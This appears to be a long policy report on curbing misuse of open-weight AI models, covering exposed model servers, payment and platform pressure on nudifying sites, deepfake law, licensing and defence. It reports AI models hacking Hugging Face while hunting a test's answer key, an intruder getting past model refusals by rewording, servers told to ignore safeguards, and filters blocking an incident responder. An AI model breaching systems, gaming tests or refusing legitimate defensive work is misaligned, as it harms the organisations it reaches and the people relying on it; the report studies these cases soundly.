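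Suppose 100 intruders use the largest open-weight models, of whom 40 buy access from a seller, 40 rent a machine, and 20 use their own or stolen servers. These proportions are guesses, as are the ones that follow. If the sellers' filters catch half of the intruders who buy access, they would stop 20 people while they worked. If half of the renters give the cloud firm true details, up to 20 more could be identified later with a court order, but only after some other clue led to the firm. For fraudsters and people who make images at home, both numbers would be close to zero.

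A customer record is therefore mostly useful after misuse has happened. It may help police link a server address from a break-in to a name, which they can't do when the model runs on a home computer. The record's value will fall as smaller models improve. Z.ai has published GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, under the permissive MIT licence. Its weights need less than half as much memory as the full model's, although most published hacking scores are for the full model.

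### Servers that anyone can use

An offender may not need to rent a machine or own a good one. In January 2026, the security research team SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys reported that over 293 days they had found about 175,000 computers in 130 countries running Ollama that strangers could reach over the internet. Ollama, a popular free program for running models locally, accepts connections only from its own machine unless the owner changes a setting, so these owners had changed it themselves, probably to use the model from a phone or another computer.

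The owners of nearly half of the servers had connected the model to tools that let it run code or contact other systems. At least 201 servers had standing instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards.

The total overstates what was available on any one day. Many of the machines appeared only intermittently, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. A good share used home connections and ran small models, which would help someone without a decent graphics card but would not give an intruder a model comparable to GLM-5.3.

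These servers create the same enforcement problem as hijacked routers. Tracing the misuse leads to an owner who has done nothing worse than choose a bad setting and who may never find out about it. There is no intermediary company that could check customers or cut anyone off. The practical remedy is to scan for open servers and have internet providers warn the owners, much as Shadowserver does with infected machines. This would cost little and, unlike a limit on downloads, would not burden anyone who uses a model properly.

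### Where the proposals stand

The US government has so far decided against restricting open weights as such. In 2024 NTIA, after asking the public about the risks of open models, recommended that the government monitor them and be ready to act, but not restrict them at that time. California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled, and operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train such a model. The shutdown duty did not cover copies in other people's hands. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later California passed SB 53, which dropped both requirements and instead required published safety plans and incident reports.

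Chinese models have revived the idea of a ban. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology from China, including downloads, but Congress has not passed it. By July 2026, as Anthropic noted, some officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies. The industry's reply, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), was that openly developed software supports most of the internet and much of the American military's work. Hugging Face was still distributing versions of GLM-5.3 in November, so no ban had taken effect. A ban on companies would do little about anonymous users, who don't bid for government contracts or have compliance departments.

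China itself may cut off the supply sooner. In July its Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly even barring public release, according to a Reuters report described by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software flaws, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports. CNAS took the draft as a sign that Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models might be ending.

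China's draft export controls cover models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore keep selling foreigners access to a model on its own servers, where it can monitor users and cut them off. The draft's effect on open-weight models depends largely on whether officials will treat posting weights on a public website as an export. The consultant Leonhard Xu, quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), pointed out that an export control is not a ban in most cases, though exporters have to register immediately. The public could comment until 15 November, with a final version to follow.

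If China did stop its developers from publishing strong hacking models, that would achieve more than any duty on American hosts, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Harris's argument that most criminals can't train a strong model would have real force for the first time. But the controls would depend on China's national interest, which could change, and they would not affect GLM-5.3 or any other model people had already downloaded.

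European rules apply to developers rather than hosts. The European Union's AI Act exempts most openly licensed general-purpose models from its documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, whose developers must assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The Act does not forbid these developers to publish the weights.

Britain has gone furthest towards making people liable for the model file itself. A government bill introduced in February 2025 would make it a crime to possess, create or distribute an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. Police would need to find only a model made or adapted to produce such images, not the images themselves. The offence is narrow enough that a host could comply by removing models built for that purpose, and uploaders would have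 to worry about prison, which a licence cannot impose. Private users would be caught only if something else led police to their computers, and a general image model that can be used for the same purpose would remain legal to own.

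## Payments, apps and platforms: limits on selling and spreading the output

Model hosts and cloud firms can do little about a small model that already runs on someone's own computer. But people who sell or spread sexual images made with it usually need websites, app stores, chat services or card companies, which can refuse to serve them. The best research on this kind of pressure concerns card companies and is about ten years older than today's image generators.

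### Three banks behind most of the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the point where sellers who advertised by spam email had the fewest alternatives. Someone selling fake Viagra this way needs a domain name, a web server, a supplier of pills and a bank that accepts card payments. From August to October 2010, the researchers collected almost a billion links from spam and used software to visit the sites and sort them by the sales organisation behind them. They then placed more than 100 orders and identified the bank that received the money for 76 of them.

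Those 76 payments went to only 13 banks. Three banks served the sellers behind more than 95% of the medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software that the spam advertised. The 95% figure assumes that all of an organisation's sites used the same bank, and the researchers found only two exceptions. Domain names and servers were far easier to replace. About 900 companies sold domain names, often for less than a dollar each in bulk, and thousands rented out servers. A new merchant account, which lets a business take card payments, took days or weeks to arrange.

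The researchers kept ordering for four more months. Many sellers changed banks, but the researchers saw only one new bank. They proposed that American banks refuse certain kinds of card payment to banks on a blacklist, which investigators could update faster than sellers could open new accounts.

### What happened when the accounts closed

Companies whose products were being counterfeited soon tried something similar. An investigator would place a test order, identify the merchant account that received the money, and send the evidence to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 25 organisations that sold medicines and 15 that sold software. They completed 429 orders over two years and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. Accounts that drew a complaint nearly always disappeared within 30 days.

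The researchers recorded what happened to their next order after an account went out of use.

| Next order | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly led to sellers losing their banks, but the evidence that they put sellers out of business is weaker, since 21% is barely more than 18%. Software sellers account for most of the effect. Orders stopped succeeding after 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that didn't. These numbers are small, but the sellers' messages support them. In November 2011 one software organisation told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language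 forum soon wrote that all the others had closed too.

McCoy and colleagues think this campaign worked because one software manufacturer complained about every seller and every new account. Complaints about sellers of medicines were less consistent, and most of those sellers found another bank.

The sellers who survived adapted, but evading enforcement drove away real customers. Two software sellers dropped the complaining company's products. In 2010 about a tenth of the medicine payments carried a false business category, such as groceries, but nearly 70% did in the last two months of the study. Some medicine sellers demanded photo identification from new customers to keep investigators out, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were still going through. McCoy (2016) later described payment firms that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

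Losing an account is also expensive for the seller. Banks that take risky customers often hold back 10% of a seller's revenue for up to 180 days and may keep it if there is trouble. A site that takes $500,000 a year would have about $25,000 held back and would lose $9,600 in sales for each week without a bank, while a test purchase costs a few tens of dollars.

### The market for fake nude pictures

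A nudifying service turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. According to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), more than 200 of these services, built on freely available models, were operating by April 2025. Another 1,700 or so would make a deepfake to order, and Visa and Mastercard helped sellers collect payment.

In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 nudifying sites, which together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month and may have earned up to $36 million a year. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or related services to 62 of them. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found dozens of apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could undress people in photographs. Apple and Google removed many of them. Both companies usually take a share of what customers spend in apps, which weakens their incentive to look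 for others.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps 11 kinds of technology that support these images, including search engines, advertising networks and payment processors. It argues that most measures target one of them at a time, so when an app or model disappears, another soon replaces it.

In August 2024, for example, San Francisco's city attorney sued 16 sites that had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of them had gone offline or stopped serving Californians, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and to stop. But Indicator still found 85 such sites to study the following month.

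In August 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked payment companies to stop serving sellers of sexual deepfakes. *Priceless* suggests that repeated test purchases from every seller would be much more useful than a letter. Investigators could make these purchases using photographs of consenting adults. Mastercard could enforce a rule it already has, which since 2021 has required banks to make sure that adult sites have documented consent from the people shown. A nudifying site that accepts any uploaded photograph can't meet that requirement.

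### Civitai and the card companies

Civitai, the image-model site, shows what card companies can achieve against a business that wants to stay respectable. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), the Oxford study, counted nearly 35,000 models of real people by searching Civitai for models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". At least one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Most of the models were LoRAs, small add-on files that let an existing image generator reproduce a particular face. An uploader could make one from 20 photographs in about 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

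Civitai's rules at the time banned suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models that could produce them, so an uploader could comply by choosing non-suggestive sample images. The site's ban on photorealistic models of children was much clearer, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models that broke it.

Few uploaders did it for money. Civitai users could tip one another in Buzz, the site's currency, and the celebrity models had earned about $1,500 in tips in total, or roughly four cents per model. Payment companies therefore had leverage over Civitai, which charged its customers, but not over the uploaders.

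In spring 2025 Civitai tightened its rules on extreme sexual content under pressure from payment companies. Its card processor withdrew anyway in May, and a few days later Civitai banned all models and images of real people. It also had legal reasons, since President Trump had just signed the Take It Down Act. The site still allowed other adult material and turned to cryptocurrency. The card companies probably helped end the most harmful part of its library, but they did not change the business as much as they wanted.

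Many of the banned models remained available elsewhere. By July 2025, reporters at 404 Media had found more than 5,000 models of real people on Hugging Face, where users had moved copies from Civitai. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) followed links that people posted on 4chan, an anonymous message board, in early 2026. It found 1,451 models that their publishers described as explicit, 98.7% of them on a single archive site. Hugging Face or Civitai had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them.

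Nearly all the links led to one archive, so that site might be a chokepoint, though anyone with the files could start another. There is no count of downloads before and after Civitai's ban, so its effect on the number of images is unknown. Newcomers now have to find out about the archive, which may put off casual users.

Models of particular people are also becoming less necessary, because a user can give a video generator one photograph and ask it to animate the person. Cui and colleagues found that SDXL, the image generator with the most add-on models, produced 36.4% of the celebrity images on 4chan but 18.2% of the others.

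### What the law asks of platforms

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime in the United States to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an image made with AI. The criminal provisions took effect when the president signed the act in May 2025, and the duties on platforms began a year later. The law firm Wiley, in *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026), called those duties the first comprehensive federal scheme for dealing with such images on online platforms.

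The Act covers sites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry users' content, and those that regularly publish intimate images without the subjects' consent. They must give people a way to request removal, and they have 48 hours after a valid request to remove the image and any identical copies they know of. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation (FTC, 2026), so a site that ignored 100 valid requests could owe about $5.3 million.

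The FTC began enforcement in May 2026 with letters reminding 15 large platforms of the deadline, and then warned 12 nudifying sites that they appeared to be breaking the law. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims could report a platform that missed the 48-hour limit.

The nudifying sites received warnings because they had no process for removal requests. A site could fix that by adding a form and keep selling. By the time anyone files a request, the customer has the finished picture on their own computer, where the site can't delete it. The Act is well designed for getting images taken off Instagram but badly designed for dealing with the sites that make them.

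Some American states have gone further. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. Mike Masnick of Techdirt condemned the apps but thought the law was so broad that it was clearly unconstitutional. Ding and colleagues found a related weakness in several state laws, which punish the "creator" of an image without making clear whether that means the user, the app or the developer of the model.

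In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to amend the EU's AI Act to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The compliance date is 2 December. The Act's exemption for free and open-source software doesn't apply to banned practices, so the ban would cover nudifying programs that are given away. But the Act places no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes.

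| Conduct involving a fake sexual image of an adult | United States, federal law | England and Wales | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making it and keeping it | Outside the Take It Down Act | A crime since February 2026 | Left to member states |
| Publishing it | A crime since May 2025 | A crime | Member states must make it a crime by June 2027 if serious harm is likely |
| Hosting it | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | Duties under the Online Safety Act | Duty to act on notices of illegal content |
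| Selling a tool that makes it | No general ban, but some state laws | Government announced a ban in December 2025 | Ban agreed in May 2026 |

Britain is therefore the strictest of the three towards individual users. It is a crime there even to ask somebody else to make the picture. Merely possessing an image generator designed for child abuse material is also an offence.

### Did people share less?

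On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. Within a week MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider cut it off. To measure how sharing changed as legal pressure increased, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, counted weekly activity on three other forums, including 4chan, from November 2024 to September 2025.

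To estimate what would have happened without the two events, the study combined other pornographic sections of the same forums into a mixture that had moved in step with the deepfake section beforehand, and used it to forecast the following months. If the events had put people off, deepfake activity would have fallen below the forecast. On all three forums it stayed at or above the forecast, and posts and requests increased.

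This is good evidence against a large immediate deterrent effect, but the increase may have other causes. Image generators were improving quickly, which would have raised deepfake activity but not other pornography, so the forecast was probably too low. On one forum, the rise began before either event. The study also ended eight months before platforms had to remove images within 48 hours, so it measured the effect of announcing the law more than the effect of enforcing it.

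The closed site, MrDeepfakes, was also smaller than it seemed. It had 1,880 contributors in an earlier count, while the deepfake sections of the two unnamed forums in the study had 12,151 and 10,160. Closing one site leaves plenty of others, much as the closure of some booters did. A service provider shut down MrDeepfakes almost overnight, but there is no sign in the study that anyone was removing images from the remaining forums.

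### AI-made child abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-made videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The charity can count only what its analysts and the public find, so the number understates the total. Better searching alone can't explain a rise this large, because video generators improved enormously over the same period.

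American figures are harder to interpret. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, but most came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it had collected to train AI. Those reports don't count images made with a model.

Altered open-weight models may be the most common tools, as Casper and colleagues report, but there is no reliable figure for their share. The closest measurement concerns sexual images of real people on 4chan. Cui and colleagues used commercial software to guess which model made each one. Stable Diffusion and SDXL accounted for 42.4% of the fully AI-generated images, and Flux for 15.3%. Among videos, Alibaba's Wan accounted for 66.5% and Tencent's Hunyuan for 7.3%. Together, these model families, which all have downloadable weights, accounted for about 58% of those images and 74% of the videos.

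Those shares don't show how many people used the models at home, because a nudifying site can run Stable Diffusion on its own servers and Alibaba sells access to some versions of Wan. The totals also exclude pictures in which only the clothing had changed, because the software couldn't trace them.

Hosted models can do as much damage as open-weight ones when their owners allow it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including 23,000 of children. Many showed people in bikinis, and not all would count as abuse material. The estimate works out to over 270,000 images a day, compared with fewer than 600 a day on the 4chan board. But xAI could restrict Grok, which nobody can do with downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion.

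### People who sell nothing

The 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied has no shop that card companies could cut off. Users post a photograph and ask for a sexual fake, and volunteers known as "wizards" make it, mostly for free. Over 41 days, the researchers collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people. They also identified 16,876 requests, at least 22.6% of which got an answer.

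About three-quarters of the requests were for people who weren't celebrities. The researchers infer that users are targeting people they know, which is probably often true, but some targets may be strangers whose pictures a user found online. The proportions are approximate because the researchers' celebrity-recognition software was right on 88 of 100 test images. Even so, the contrast with the celebrity models on Civitai is large. An acquaintance's face is of no commercial interest, and the picture rarely leaves the thread where it appears.

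That makes the 48-hour rule hard to use, because the person pictured has to know the image exists. Matching software can recognise an exact or nearly exact copy of a reported image, but a user can generate a new one from the same photograph in minutes.

Police may have more success against the volunteers. The researchers counted 61 who posted under a consistent name and made about a fifth of the material. The ten busiest made roughly 3,260 items, or 13.5% of the total. Stopping those ten might reduce output by more than 13.5%, because requests rose when the busiest one opened a new thread. But 17 of the 61 also gave technical advice, which taught others who could replace them.

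Asking a volunteer to make the picture also leaves a request that the target might find, which making it at home does not. Some volunteers wanted the target's name and her relationship to the person asking. A woman who finds such a post may recognise a photograph that only a few friends had, and a British court could convict the friend who posted it for the request alone. A graphics card with 8 GB of memory is enough to run SDXL, so a friend who had one would not have needed to post a request. Videos need about 24 GB, so many people still depend on websites or volunteers to make them.

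### Cryptocurrency and closed groups

When card companies withdraw, a seller can ask for cryptocurrency, but customers may not follow. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied a leaked database from the booter vDOS, covering July 2014 to July 2016. After researchers and police disrupted its PayPal payments, vDOS switched to Bitcoin, but customers who had paid by ordinary means were unlikely to switch with it. McCoy and colleagues reported that software sellers who lost their card accounts in 2011 and 2012 also tried PayPal and Bitcoin, with little success.

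Paying in cryptocurrency is easier now, and a popular site can survive without its old card processor, as Civitai has. A nudifying site that loses card payments will therefore probably lose its casual customers and keep its determined ones. Having to open an account at an exchange might be enough to deter a teenager who wants a fake picture of a classmate. If so, cutting off cards would do the most good where the victims are schoolchildren. Investigators can sometimes trace bitcoin payments, as they did in the Welcome to Video case.

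Fraudsters don't face this difficulty, because they choose the method of payment and talk the victim through it. A pensioner who has never owned cryptocurrency may still put cash into a bitcoin machine while a cloned voice stays on the line. Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to refund most victims tricked into making a bank transfer, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. This gives the receiving bank a reason to check its customers more closely, but the rule doesn't cover cryptocurrency transfers.

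Closed chat groups make it harder to put pressure on platforms, more than cryptocurrency makes it harder to put pressure on payments. In October 2024 Wired found at least 50 bots on the messaging service Telegram that offered to make sexual images. Together they had about 4 million monthly users. Telegram could delete the bots because they ran on its service, and it did so after Wired asked about them. Cui and colleagues found invitations to Telegram and Discord groups in the 4chan threads, and some volunteers used their free pictures to advertise paid work there.

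A seller who needs new customers has to post such invitations where strangers can see them, so police can see them too. A group of five friends doesn't need to advertise, and an encrypted service can't read what they send. If one of them makes the pictures with a model on a home computer, the group needs no app store, card company or public website, and the police will probably find out only if a member tells someone or an image spreads outside the group.

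## What enforcement costs lawful users, and how far defence can replace it

A government would have to make hosts identify everyone who downloads a model, or stop developers from publishing some models, to reach people who make sexual images at home and share them only among friends. Most of those affected would be programmers, students, companies and researchers who have never misused a model.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

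US courts might strike down a limit on releasing model weights before anyone learned whether it worked. If publishing weights counts as speech, a law that makes developers get a licence first is a prior restraint, which means it restricts speech before it takes place. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional.

The nearest precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, developed an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, and export rules required him to get the State Department's permission before sharing it. The department refused permission for both the source code and an academic paper describing the algorithm. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech, as an article in Lawfare recounts. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear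 the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did.

The same reasoning probably does not cover weights. Programmers write source code in a language that other programmers can read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that training produces and nobody can read. A different Lawfare article argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, though it accepts that this is contestable. If it is right, the government would need a compelling reason for any restriction and would have to keep the restriction narrow. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. ChatGPT can name a favourite Beatle whom neither the user nor anyone at OpenAI would choose, so it is hard to treat the answer as one person's message to another. Even so, the article accepts that some laws on weights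 could be unconstitutional.

In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) focuses on what models produce rather than their weights. He argues that treating AI output as speech is better than letting the government decide what a model may tell people.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. Without them, a court that later decided weights were speech could throw out the whole system. The Supreme Court set the usual conditions in 1965, in a case about film censorship. The censor has to decide quickly, go to court if it wants to ban the film, and prove its case there, and the court has to rule promptly. Officials also need definite written standards, so that they can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.

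Current American practice is far from this. In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) described a "de facto" licensing system for AI models, based on a framework the Trump administration had not published. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Developers can't show that they meet a standard they haven't seen, and judges can't check whether officials applied it fairly.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the government could fix these problems by publishing its standards and accepting deadlines for its decisions and review by a judge. The free-speech objection also applies only to limits on release, not to fraud prosecutions, a bank's decision to delay a payment, or the phone rules.

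### What identity checks would collect

The cloud rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have made providers verify the identity of foreigners who rent machines. A similar rule for model hosts would affect far more people. Users download gpt-oss-120b about three million times a month. If one in 10,000 of those downloads leads to misuse, which is a guess, a host that checked everyone would collect about 300 useful records a month and nearly three million useless ones. Offenders could also avoid the check by copying the file from a friend.

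Some lawful users have good reasons to stay anonymous. A journalist with leaked documents may choose a local model because nobody else will see the text, and may not want a record of downloading the model. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda, because having to ask would deter people from reading it. An American who had to register to download a Chinese model could make a similar argument.

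Databases of identity documents also attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders who had broken into an outside contractor might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, many of which users had sent in to prove their age.

These objections are weaker for cloud firms, which already have a customer's name and payment card and would learn little more from a check. Checks on people who rent large machines therefore seem much easier to justify than checks on people who download files. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic sites to verify visitors' ages, so the Constitution doesn't rule out every identity check on lawful material.

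### Small developers and researchers

Compliance costs fall hardest on small organisations because many are fixed. If a testing and reporting programme costs $300,000 a year, it takes 30% of the income of a start-up that earns $1 million and 0.0003% of the income of a company that earns $100 billion. A graduate student who alters a model and shares the result has no income to pay for such a programme. The phone rules had a similar effect on small carriers with old equipment, many of which still can't sign their calls.

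Safety researchers also need weights they can alter. The experiments on safeguards that survive further training, for instance, consisted of repeated attempts to destroy them. A hosted provider might allow such work on its own models, but researchers would then need permission from the company whose safeguards they wanted to break.

The usual reply is to exempt small models and small developers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department did something like this when it restricted exports of the most advanced closed weights but let developers publish open ones without a licence. It judged that the benefits "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models", according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The exemption also covered almost all derivative models, but the department began to withdraw the whole rule that May.

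An exemption based on size gets harder to defend as small models improve. Keeping the current threshold will exempt models that have become dangerous, while lowering it will bring students and start-ups under the rules.

### Power in a few hands

A gatekeeper can make mistakes or abuse its position without its customers finding out. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its filters passed risky requests to an older model. Users saw a notice unless the request concerned distillation. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible two days later, according to the Stimson Center.

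Critics also suspect the motives of companies that ask for limits. The full headline of Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) adds that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that people now often invoke AI safety to promote regulation that protects established companies. The suspicion is reasonable, but a rule can be right even if the company asking for it profits. Nvidia and Hugging Face profit from having no rule, so judging by motives alone would discredit nearly everyone in the debate.

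Operation Choke Point shows how pressure on payments can affect lawful businesses. In 2013 the US Justice Department began sending subpoenas to banks and payment processors that moved money for fraudulent merchants. The department had good reason to do this, because a bank can tell that something is wrong when customers dispute a huge share of a merchant's charges. In January 2014 a small North Carolina bank, Four Oaks, agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored such signs.

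But banks were also reading a list published in 2011 by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many of them. The list gave examples of merchants associated with high-risk activity, and put sellers of firearms, coins, fireworks and pornography alongside Ponzi schemes. Gun dealers and payday lenders reported that their banks had closed their accounts. A bank earns little from a small gun shop and could lose a great deal in an investigation, so it had an incentive to close the account without checking whether the shop had done anything wrong. The FDIC removed the list in July 2014, and the Justice Department confirmed in August 2017 that the operation was over.

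The number of account closures the operation caused is disputed. An internal Justice Department review in 2015 found that the department's lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful lenders, and banks also close accounts for their own reasons. But the incentive existed regardless of the lawyers' intent, and it would apply to AI too. If regulators told card companies that "AI image services" were high risk, the companies might drop art tools and medical illustrators along with nudifying sites.

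The campaign against counterfeit software that McCoy and colleagues described largely avoided this, because each complaint concerned one merchant's conduct rather than a whole type of business. A merchant that loses its account also needs a way to see the evidence and appeal.

### When defenders lose their tools

In July 2026 an intruder broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent carried out the whole attack in many thousands of actions.

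Hugging Face wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the intrusion. It first tried leading hosted models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Its staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that this analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Fortune (2026) also reported the episode. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused, and identifies the intruder as OpenAI's own models, which were looking for the answer key to a hacking test.

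Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in the story. But the company added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Ng drew the stronger conclusion that open models make cyber defence easier.

A second case from 2026 suggests that filters don't stop intruders very reliably either. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren concludes that only the user's intent separates lawful security work from crime, and a filter can't determine intent from the request.

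Providers can check the user instead. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic merged its programmes for security professionals into three levels of access. This should help organisations that sign up in advance. It does less for a small company that has never applied and discovers a break-in on a Saturday, and it doesn't help anyone who can't send confidential logs to an outside firm. The objection that limits take tools from defenders is therefore strong against a general ban on open-weight models, but weaker against a ban on only those much better at attack than GLM-5.2, because GLM-5.2 was enough for Hugging Face's purpose.

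### Stopping the payment instead of the voice

Because enforcement burdens lawful users, it would be better if the targets of misuse could protect themselves. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* predicts that AI policy will come to resemble fraud prevention more than uranium controls. The comparison is apt for voice-cloning fraud.

The simplest protection is for the pensioner to hang up and dial the grandchild's usual number. A fraudster can fake an incoming call's number but usually can't redirect an outgoing call, so the quality of the cloned voice no longer matters. Families can also agree on a secret word. Both methods are free, but a frightened person has to remember them while the caller insists that there is no time and that the grandchild's phone is broken.

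Banks can help stop scams because, unlike the victim, their staff aren't frightened. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay gives a relative or a bank employee time to ask questions, and it works the same way whether a human or a model made the call. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email and made spoofed phone calls, but this is a single case from the company that sells the model.

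Delays also inconvenience honest customers. Suppose that 100 of every million transfers are fraudulent, and that a bank's software flags 60 of them and 0.5% of the honest ones. The bank would delay about 5,000 honest payments, or about 83 for every fraud it stopped. It could reduce that number by holding only large first payments to a new recipient, since many of these frauds take that form. Most honest customers would probably accept a delay of a day or two on such a payment, unless they were buying a house.

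Fraudsters would then push victims towards cash, gift cards and cryptocurrency. The bank can still question the withdrawal, but it can't intervene once the money has left the account. On balance, defence can replace much of the enforcement here, partly because the money has to leave an account that a regulated company controls.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Software can be defended in a similar way, by repairing flaws before anyone exploits them. Each publicly recorded flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 in another count. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. According to the statistics site Zero Day Clock, some of it is because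 more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

Attackers use few of these flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a VulnCheck report (Garrity, 2026), put the share at 1.4% in the first half of 2026, down from 2.7% in late 2023, and it was still about 1.4% in November. Researchers at Cisco (reported in Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*) and Google (reported in Greig, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*) also found that the number of exploited flaws had increased.

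| Reported by | Period | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity, from VulnCheck's data | First half of 2026 against the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Hinton, from Cisco's analysis | Year on year, published in October 2026 | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Greig, from Google's analysis | January to August 2026 | Monthly total doubled | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |

Attackers use a steady 1.4% of flaws, but the total is now much larger, so the number they use has grown. If that share holds for the first 100,222 flaws of 2026, attackers will have used about 1,400 of them. Google's count averages nearly 18 a month in 2026, up from fewer than 11 a month in 2025. Criminals may also exploit a flaw months after its publication, so the figures for 2026 will rise.

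A low share of exploited flaws does help defenders decide what to repair first. When Microsoft issued 1,415 advisories in October, attackers had exploited only one of the flaws. Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that security teams should set priorities by evidence of attacks, which of their machines are exposed, and how much harm a break-in would do. VulnCheck sells this kind of evidence, but the argument doesn't depend on its figures, since no organisation can install a thousand patches at once.

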